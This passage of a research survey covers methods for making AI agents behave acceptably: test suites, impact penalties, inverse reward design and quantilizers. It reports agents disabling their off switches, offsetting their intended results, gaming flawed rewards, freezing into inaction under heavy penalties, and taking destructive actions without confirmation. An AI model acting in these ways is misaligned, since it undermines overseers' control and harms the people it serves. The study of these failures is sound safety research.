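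This could fail if the stronger system finds a catastrophic action that the weaker one can't recognize, or if harmless actions confuse the weaker one into raising false alarms. The center still expects to find a workable specification of catastrophe sooner than a method for estimating how rarely an agent violates it, so it hasn't made the specification a priority. That may be reasonable for doomsday devices, where the acceptable alternatives are very different from the catastrophic actions, but a hospital has to judge much closer cases.

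### Tests that work for many agents

In a game with fixed rules, testers can state at least some predicates exactly. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that plays a strategy game by predicting what will happen after each possible move. They asked AI researchers to write rules for what should never appear in those predictions. For example, a base can't regain health in this game, so a prediction that its health will rise is an error. One rule can check an enormous number of predictions, and the participants found previously unknown flaws. But these rules test whether the agent understands its world, and the hospital robot might correctly predict that the patient will still be on the floor in five minutes and drive on anyway.

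More recently, researchers have tried to produce test suites that developers can reuse. Most automatic methods search for situations in which one policy fails, and those situations may be useless for testing the next policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of policies to select tests that are difficult for policies in general.

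Their test design is simple. A test *x* consists of a starting state and a key, a number that fixes every random event that follows. In Seaquest, a game about steering a submarine, a test might start with the submarine between two enemies and short of oxygen. A policy fails if its game ends within the first ten steps. Write O(x, π) = 1 if policy π fails the test and 0 if it passes. With *m* policies, the difficulty of the test is

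difficulty(x) = (1/m) · Σ O(x, πⱼ) if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise.

If 12 of 15 policies fail, the difficulty is 0.8. If all 15 fail, it is 0, because the failure may have been unavoidable. The method also groups the tests by the behavior they provoke and keeps the hardest in each group, so the suite doesn't fill up with copies of one problem.

Betten and colleagues tried this on four small arcade games, using 15 policies to select the tests and 20 others to measure how hard they were. When an existing tool supplied the candidate tests, the 20 policies failed about 61 percent of the Seaquest tests selected with 15 policies, compared with 50 percent of those selected with a single policy. The suites selected with 15 policies were also harder in the other games, by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. The check for hopeless situations was useful because, in one game, only 38 percent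 of the failures found with a single policy came from situations that any of the policies could survive.

This method relies on evidence that some policy managed a response, rather than on a person's judgment that the response is obvious. That evidence can mislead, because the key fixes all the random events and a policy may survive through a lucky move that no sensible player would have chosen. More seriously, the method drops any test that every policy fails. If all 15 hospital robots learned from the same delivery reward, they would probably all drive around the patient. Even if the pass criterion counted this as a failure, the method would give the test a difficulty of 0 and drop it.

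### Agents built on language models

Agents built on language models write text and operate other software, so more responses can be acceptable. They can also behave differently each time they receive the same request. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe correctness for these agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". A test therefore has to allow legitimate variation and still catch failures.

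Ordinary unit tests, which have definite answers, can check some parts of an LLM-based agent. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) suggests writing data to the agent's memory and reading it back, or checking whether one user can access another's memory. The language model's output varies, so the paper compares expected behavior with a *trace*, a record of what the agent did.

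Huo and colleagues want testers to make assertions about this whole record, including the tools the agent used and the changes it made, and to check them over repeated runs. Take an invented agent that manages hospital appointments. A patient asks it to move Thursday's check-up to next week and mentions that their chest has hurt since the morning. A tester could run this 50 times and require the following:

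- In every run, the agent tells the patient to seek urgent help or alerts a nurse.
- In every run, all other patients' appointments stay as they were.
- In at least 45 runs, it also moves the check-up or asks whether the patient still wants to.

The first requirement accepts either of two reasonable behaviors, as Knott and colleagues suggested, and does not prescribe the wording. The first two requirements together work like Christiano's predicate, since the agent fails if it violates either one even once. The third concerns ordinary usefulness, where an occasional lapse is tolerable.

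Fifty runs are enough for the third requirement but not for the others. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 0.058. So an agent that ignores the chest pain in one conversation out of 18 still has a more than 5 percent chance of passing all 50 runs. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would cover only this one message.

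Current practice lags behind this. Developers can inspect traces with commercial tools, but Huo and colleagues report that they rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. In the open-source agent projects the researchers cite, only 7 or 8 percent of tests address issues such as security, privacy, performance and compliance with policy. Testers also have no widely accepted measure of when a suite covers enough. For conventional software, they can at least count how many lines of code their tests have run, but the appointment agent could run every line in testing without ever receiving a message about chest pain.

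## Does penalizing side effects make behavior acceptable by default?

Every method so far needs someone to anticipate the situation, or at least what would count as failure in it. Researchers who study side effects try to do without that. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not require, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't disturb, but the designer can subtract an *impact penalty* from the reward. The penalty grows with how much the agent changes the world, and the designer hopes it will lead the agent to leave alone whatever the designer forgot to mention.

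*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a reason to expect a penalty on side effects to work. People already like their surroundings fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This reasoning applies to the furniture in a hospital but not to a patient lying in the corridor, whose situation people would want changed.

### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choices that go into an impact penalty. At each step the agent receives

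r − λ · d(s; s′).

Here *r* is the task reward and *s* is the state the agent has reached. The *baseline* s′ is the state to compare it with, such as the one that would have followed had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* d measures the difference between the two states, and the *weight* λ sets how much that difference counts against the task reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) fits most published proposals into this formula.

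A weighted penalty on side effects is more flexible than a ban. A robot that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the robot would break eggs to make an omelette but wouldn't break a vase to save two seconds.

The obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push the box sideways, where the box can still be moved, or down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the robot ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes get the maximum penalty, so the robot takes the shorter route and jams the box in the corner. For the same reason, breaking one vase gets the same penalty as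 breaking a hundred.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how many options the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S* of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The term reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It equals γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps in the quickest route and the discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 1, it is 1 for states the agent can reach and 0 for the rest. The maximum with 0 ensures that only losses count. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable, so the penalty is larger than for pushing it sideways.

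### A short path through a vase

In a hypothetical room with two rows of three squares, a robot starts at the top left and has to get to the top right. A vase stands on the square between them and breaks if the robot enters that square. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per move. It can go straight through the vase in two moves, or around it along the bottom row in four.

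A state of this room consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase. The robot can't be on the vase's square while the vase is whole, so there are five states with a whole vase and six with a broken one. At the start the robot can reach all 11, but once it has broken the vase, it can reach only six. With γ = 1, the deviation is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45. Taking the bottom row adds no penalty, since the robot can always go back.

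| Route | Moves | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 8 − 5λ/11 |
| Round the vase | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The two routes are equally good when 5λ/11 = 2, so the robot's choice changes at a weight of λ = 4.4. With a weight of 4, the robot breaks the vase and scores about 6.2 points. With a weight of 5, breaking it would score only 5.7, so the robot goes round.

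This calculation penalizes the broken vase once, on the move that breaks it. If the baseline is instead the starting state, the robot incurs the penalty again on the next move, because the room still differs from that state. The robot's choice then changes at λ = 2.2, so a weight of 3 would save the vase with the starting-state baseline but not with the one used in this calculation.

The formula is also less sensitive to the scale of damage than it looks. If the room holds a hundred vases and we ignore the robot's position, each vase the robot breaks halves the number of arrangements it can still reach. Compared with an undisturbed room, breaking one vase gives a deviation of 1/2, breaking two gives 3/4, and breaking all hundred gives almost exactly 1, so each vase after the first few adds little to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps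 with weights learned from people, which would again require human judgment.

### Counting goals instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what an action does to the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call the method *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return the agent could get under Rᵢ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

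penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by the scale keeps the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the penalty. The penalty is meant to work because goals overlap. Breaking a machine in a factory interferes with almost anything one might want to do there, including whatever the designers should have asked for. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and in a test with the box, five were enough to keep the robot from jamming it in the corner.

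The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage the agent from disabling its own off-switch. Doing so lets it keep abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In the grid that tests this, the agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalized for both left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also gives the agent less reason to make changes people would welcome.

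In these grids, the agent never finishes its task if the penalty weight λ is above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the run, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so the agent nets 1 − λ.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the question of why side effects matter, and answer that we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore add a bonus for still being able to do future tasks. In a world without chance events it is

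bonus(s) = λ · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′).

Each future task *i* is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. The agent is nᵢ steps away from that state, and an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far is nᵢ′ steps away. D(s) is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ before then.

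Each task's contribution to the bonus depends on whichever agent is more steps away from completing it. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is three steps from the flowers while the idle agent is five steps away, the task contributes 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Getting closer would add nothing, but moving more than five steps away from the flowers would reduce the bonus. A task the idle agent could never do contributes nothing, so the agent gains nothing by keeping that task possible. In a world without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that no behavior in such a world earns a higher bonus than doing nothing.

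### Each baseline fails somewhere

The designer might compare the present state with the starting state, with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, or with what would have happened if it had done nothing on only the last step (the *stepwise* baseline). Researchers have found a case that causes problems for each.

Suppose a robot has to cross a conveyor-belt restaurant while a dish of sushi moves toward a customer who will eat it. If the robot's side-effect penalty compares everything with the starting state, the robot has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, and they observed it with both relative reachability and attainable utility. The future-task bonus has the same flaw if it leaves out the idle agent. In the 2020 experiments, an approximate version of the bonus interfered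 an average of 0.64 times per run without the idle agent and 0.05 times with it.

Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing since the start removes that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot incurs a penalty for it at every step. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the intended result in this way is called *offsetting*.

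The stepwise baseline prevents this because the robot is penalized for each change only once, but it can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the robot isn't penalized for breaking it. The usual fix is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two. In these simulations, the agent generally does nothing after the action, so, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent that jumps can't take its own landing into account.

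Even with these simulations, the penalty fails in an example from the 2020 paper. A robot goes out to shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The robot receives the penalty for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the robot has no reason to close it.

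| Baseline | Takes the sushi away | Puts the rescued vase back | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction on the last step | No | No | No |

The table covers relative reachability with γ below 1. With γ = 1, the baseline of inaction since the start passes all three tests, because the robot can still put the vase back and so has lost nothing. But that version ignores every reversible change, however annoying, and an agent using it disabled the off switch in Krakovna and colleagues' test.

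Closing the door and putting the vase back both cancel an earlier effect, but we want the agent to do only the first. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each effect. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, while keeping the vase intact was the goal of the task. An agent with a causal model of its surroundings could preserve the consequences of its goal and undo its other effects.

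A simpler remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that the reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects, that many tasks have no point at which they are done, and that the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. They consider the problem unsolved.

These penalties assume that doing nothing is harmless, but a car on a winding road will soon crash if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that with the stepwise baseline, the agent would not be penalized for spilling a passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing with inaction since the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver at full speed, because the car would still have crashed. Experts could write a safer default, such as following the road, but they would then be specifying acceptable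 behavior for a particular setting, as the designers of fallback controllers do.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

An impact penalty measures how much has changed, which is only loosely related to how bad the change is. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Given one reaction that produces a little toxic waste and another that produces a lot of oxygen, the controller picks the toxic one. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a low one doesn't change which reaction the controller picks. If the controller found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

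Designers can choose auxiliary rewards that distinguish oxygen from poison, but they then have to specify the value of every kind of change, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Small actions can also have large but meaningless consequences. In a chaotic environment, a robot that crosses the room changes next month's weather. The better an agent predicts such consequences, the larger the penalty for every move, until the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight so that the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. Describing the world in coarser terms helps a little, but even a coarse description can include the weather.

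Turner and colleagues suggest finding the penalty weight cautiously, by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works if there is a range of weights at which the agent is both useful and safe, and if the steps are small enough to land in that range. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing useful to causing harm.

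### The SafeLife experiments

These examples take place in rooms with a handful of squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder environment based on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Nearby green patterns have no effect on the score, and many fall apart if the agent disturbs a single cell.

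The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have been without the agent. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing new cells at random, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare averages over 1,000 later time steps instead of two single boards.

Agents trained without a penalty reduced their disruption by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their task. After that they became more skillful but no safer. On still boards, a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting board gave a tolerable compromise. The agents still did a lot of damage, though, and larger penalty weights made them do nothing. The penalty backfired on boards with spawners, where agents preferred to destroy the spawners because that kept the board closer to its starting state.

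Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. They used a single auxiliary reward that nobody had designed. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how to maximize it, and the last 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty, while the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. (One task needed an extra million steps, and the task with spawners used a slightly different schedule.)

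| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a still board | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

This is striking because nothing in the training indicated that green cells mattered. The simple penalty on changes to the starting board protected green cells better than attainable utility did in two of the three tasks without spawners, but its agent earned less reward. Near spawners, that agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

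The size of the benefit is less certain. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. When they repeated the first task with the same settings, the penalized agent caused just over half the usual side effects, up from 28 percent. The penalty still helped when every run took place on a new level. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave surprisingly poor results, which Turner and colleagues couldn't explain. Raising the final penalty weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it eventually stopped moving.

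An agent that stands still for a whole episode gets a perfect side-effect score in SafeLife. The score only measures damage the agent causes, so it can't show whether the agent would protect a green pattern from damage by something else.

### Reading preferences from the room

Impact penalties treat the existing state of the world as good without specifying what is good about it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to work that out. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a room where people have lived for years, they have probably been walking around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a clean carpet beside a paved path. A robot that never saw anyone avoid the carpet can still infer that people did.

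Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all trips across the room. After ten trips, the chance that it is still standing is 1 in 1,024 if the person doesn't care about it and close to 1 if they do, so an intact vase is strong evidence that they care.

Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to all preferences at once. They describe a state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and a person's reward as a weighted sum θ·f(s). For each possible set of weights θ, the method considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up the probabilities:

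p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀.

It assumes that people usually choose actions with higher expected reward. It then picks the θ that makes the present state most likely and adds the result to the reward the designer specified.

A robot penalized for any change from the starting state immediately broke a toy train running on a track in the room, to keep the train where it was. Shah and colleagues' method left the train running. It treated the train's being unbroken as evidence of the owner's preferences, but not the train's position, because a moving train could be anywhere on its track whatever the owner wanted.

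Another test requires the robot to do more than avoid damage. A train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. When the robot arrives, the train is running and one of two batteries is gone. The designer has asked the robot only to go to a purple door. The method infers that the owner wants the train to run, so the robot fetches the remaining battery and puts it in. Relative reachability fails this test because it penalizes using up a battery, which is irreversible.

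The method also inferred that the owner dislikes spare batteries, since the evidence fits that equally well. And it failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. The owner would never have broken that vase, whether they cared about it or not, so its condition was no evidence, and the robot walked through it. The impact penalties saved that vase. (The failure depends on the robot knowing where the owner started.)

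These rooms were tiny, and the researchers supplied the features and the rules of the environment by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. With these, simulated robots could reproduce a skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it well, which is still much simpler than inferring a hospital's priorities.

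### The patient on the floor

The hospital robot's reward gave 35 points for driving round the patient and 15 for calling for help and then driving on. An impact penalty doesn't close this 20-point gap. The penalty for driving past is no larger than for any other trip, because the patient would be on the floor without the robot too. Driving past met Marklund and colleagues' standard for the same reason. Calling for help brings a nurse from the desk and gets the patient back to bed. If the penalty covers all changes, as in attainable utility preservation, it penalizes the call for these effects and the gap widens.

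Adding "patients are safe" to the auxiliary goals wouldn't fix this, because calling makes that goal easier to achieve, and the formula penalizes improvements as well as losses.

Krakovna and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but that these don't count as the agent's side effects because the agent does not cause them. That is a reasonable definition of a side effect, but a hospital needs a stricter definition of acceptable behavior.

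Comparing with the starting state would give the robot a reason to help, because the patient was safely in bed when the shift began and a death in the corridor would make many future states unreachable. But the same baseline leads a robot to take sushi from customers before they can eat it, and it might also lead a robot to block the exit when a patient tries to go home. In each case the robot could prevent something irreversible, and it can't tell from reachability alone which of these events people want.

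The problem is worse if the robot knocked the patient over. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the collision when it happens. After that, the baseline includes the patient lying on the floor, so driving away adds no further penalty.

Shah and colleagues' method does better in principle, because its robot can learn that something needs doing. If patients fall now and then but the corridors are clear at the start of the shift, the robot can infer that somebody has been picking the patients up. To infer this, it needs a feature for people on the floor and a fair idea of how often patients fall, so its designers would still have had to think of the situation.

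### Agents that use software

Nobody can count the reachable states of a company's mailboxes and databases. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be anything that gives an action a score. For each action *a*, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

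where qᵢ is the score from overseer *i* and a₀ is a cautious default action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is.

They also have an answer to the problem of choosing the weight, which is to adjust it during use:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step *t*, from 0 to 1; α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate; and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm ends up at or below α, even if the situations keep changing, provided that the default action is always harmless and the overseers always score other actions differently from it.

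They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labeled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each choice was, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each watching for one kind of wrong, such as harm or dishonesty. In separate calls, Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations in each choice, and the default was the choice with the fewest. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

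| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method came close to its targets, and the loosest one did not reduce reward. However, it controls a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It can learn only from violations that are reported to it. The formula also penalizes any difference from the default, including an action that every overseer thinks is much better. The default in these games can be an active choice. Helping someone could therefore be the default, but only if the model that counts violations includes walking past as a violation.

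Other researchers focus on whether an action can be undone. An agent can learn this from the order of events. For example, if vases are whole in earlier observations and broken in later ones, but never the reverse, breaking is probably irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trace this idea to work by Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2021. In their own system, the developer of each software tool declares whether the tool computes something, reads data, writes data that the user can correct later, or is *destructive*, meaning that nobody can undo the change. Sending an email is destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipient may have read it.

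These labels allow a simple automatic check of whether a run is *effect-safe*, meaning that the user confirmed every destructive action, the agent never repeated an action that has a further effect when repeated, and it read the relevant data before changing any. On the main test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times before training on examples. Training raised its task success from 53 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of task and from 74 to 83 percent in an online shop it had never seen. The habit of asking first carried over less well, because the model had tied it to particular tool names and lost much of it when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

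Larger models have similar trouble. According to a 2026 study by Li that Kovalenko and Redchych cite, frontier agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 percent of runs in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. An agent that does this might pay a bill twice or book two appointments.

Asking before doing anything irreversible is a good rule, and it applies even to tools and situations its designers didn't anticipate, but it only covers what the agent does. In the earlier example, a patient mentions chest pain to an appointment agent. If the agent looks up Thursday's check-up, moves it to next week and ignores the pain, the run is still effect-safe, because the agent read before writing, repeated nothing and destroyed nothing.

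## How can an agent act cautiously when it is unsure what the reward should have been?

An impact penalty subtracts a term from the designer's reward. Other methods change how the agent makes decisions, so that it allows for the reward being wrong. The agent might work out what else the designer could have meant, stay close to what people would do, or assume the worst and ask for help. Each approach has a mathematical argument behind it, but each needs the designer to supply something trustworthy at the start.

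### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, turn that idea into a calculation, *inverse reward design*. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behavior, by her true standard, in the environment she has in mind:

P(written | true) ∝ exp(β · V).

V is the true reward that the robot would earn on average in the training environment by following the written one. The number β expresses how good the designer is at her job. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one that works. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

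P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) · P(true),

where P(true) is the robot's *prior*, its belief before it sees the written reward.

Suppose the training map offers two ways to the target, five squares of dirt or three squares of grass. The designer writes a reward of −1 per square of dirt and −3 per square of grass, and doesn't mention lava. The robot takes the dirt path, which scores −5 instead of −9. Two candidates for the reward she really wants match the written one on dirt and grass, but one gives −100 per square of lava and the other +100. The training map has no lava, so if the robot thought the candidates equally likely before seeing the written reward, it still does.

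The robot does learn something about grass from the designer's choice of reward. Suppose β = 1 and her only alternative was a reward that sends the robot over the grass. If she dislikes grass as much as her written reward implies, the probability that she chooses that reward is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), or 98 percent. If she thinks grass is no worse than dirt, it is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 12 percent.

On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and one of lava, or go around on six squares of dirt.

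| Route | Written reward | Lava at −100 | Lava at +100 | Average of the two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | −102 | +98 | −2 | −102 |
| Around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

In "Inverse Reward Design" (Hadfield-Menell et al.), a robot encounters lava that its designer didn't anticipate when writing the reward. If the robot takes the written reward literally, it drives into the lava. It does the same if it maximizes the average over the rewards the designer might have intended, because averaging discards the uncertainty. The paper therefore has the robot pick the route with the best worst case across those possible rewards, and this route goes around the lava. The robot avoids lava because it has no evidence about what lava is worth, even though it doesn't know that lava is hot.

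Worst-case planning needs a reference point for its scores, because adding a constant to every score under one candidate reward function doesn't change which route that candidate favors but can change which candidate looks worst. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it will tend to stay put whenever the candidates disagree strongly. Comparing with what the robot encountered in training worked best in the experiments, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

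Those experiments used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. In the easy version, the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the harder version, it received 50 raw numbers per square and had no lava detector. The researchers fitted its reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, so the reward it gave lava was arbitrary. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one.

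Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If a robot represents terrain only by its color values, there may be no weighting of red, green and blue that expresses what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that *Inverse reward design* also assumes knowledge of which rewards the designer could have written and what behavior each would produce.

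Mechergui and Sreedharan object that the robot may have no single true reward to infer if the designer misunderstands the environment, as in their example of the two switches. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the lava case, where the designer understood her map and hadn't thought of other maps.

Worst-case planning may keep the robot from helping the patient in the corridor. A person on the floor is as new to the robot as lava, so the planner would keep away, perhaps by taking another corridor. Calling the ward desk about a patient is also new, and some candidate reward will penalize it, so the planner may not call. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that robots will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

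### Choosing among things people would do

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* relies on how people behave instead of on guesses about what they want. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the rule. The agent starts from a *base policy*, such as the actions a person might take, each with its usual frequency. It ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. It imitates people when *q* = 1, and as *q* approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that anyone would ever take.

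The rule limits the harm that the reward function misses, and the proof takes two lines. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best fraction and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the unmeasured harm from action *a*. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

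Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base policy would cause, and the designer does not have to specify the harm.

Suppose human porters take a reckless shortcut once in every 1,000 trips, and it does 1,000 points of damage. Their average damage is 1 point per trip. The shortcut is also the fastest trip, so an agent that maximizes speed takes it every time and averages 1,000 points. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the fastest 100 of those 1,000 trips. It takes the shortcut once in 100 trips on average, so its average damage is 10 points, which equals the limit of 1/q times the human average.

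Quantilizing works well only when faults are rare. Suppose one porter in ten would drive a trolley past a patient on the floor, and that these are the fastest tenth. The same quantilizer, with q = 0.1, then drives past every time. The bound still holds, since neglect is exactly ten times as common as among the porters, but it doesn't protect the patient. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer would drive past one time in five.

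The guarantee also assumes that the reward function misses harms but not large benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, no *q* below 1 gives any guarantee, and only plain imitation does. For example, a porter who stops to help a patient produces a benefit that the delivery reward doesn't count, and selecting trips by speed excludes such porters.

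Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If the agent samples a new action at each step with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy. Sampling a whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a base policy for whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using recorded human play as the base policy and a deliberately flawed reward. Agents that maximized the reward exploited its flaws in all three. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop along, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games. With q = 0.01, quantilizing also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but it did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied.

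*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) replaces the human base policy with a random choice among states. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, then settles in one picked at random from those with high observed reward. If few states have a falsely inflated reward, the agent probably ends up in a good one. Visiting every state may be fine in a simulation, but a hospital can't let a robot do it, because in some of those states the robot has run someone over.

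*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution is supposed to come from. It also warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is unsure about the whole world, including its rewards. It considers a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and earn after any action, and it updates its belief in each as evidence comes in. It can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At every step:

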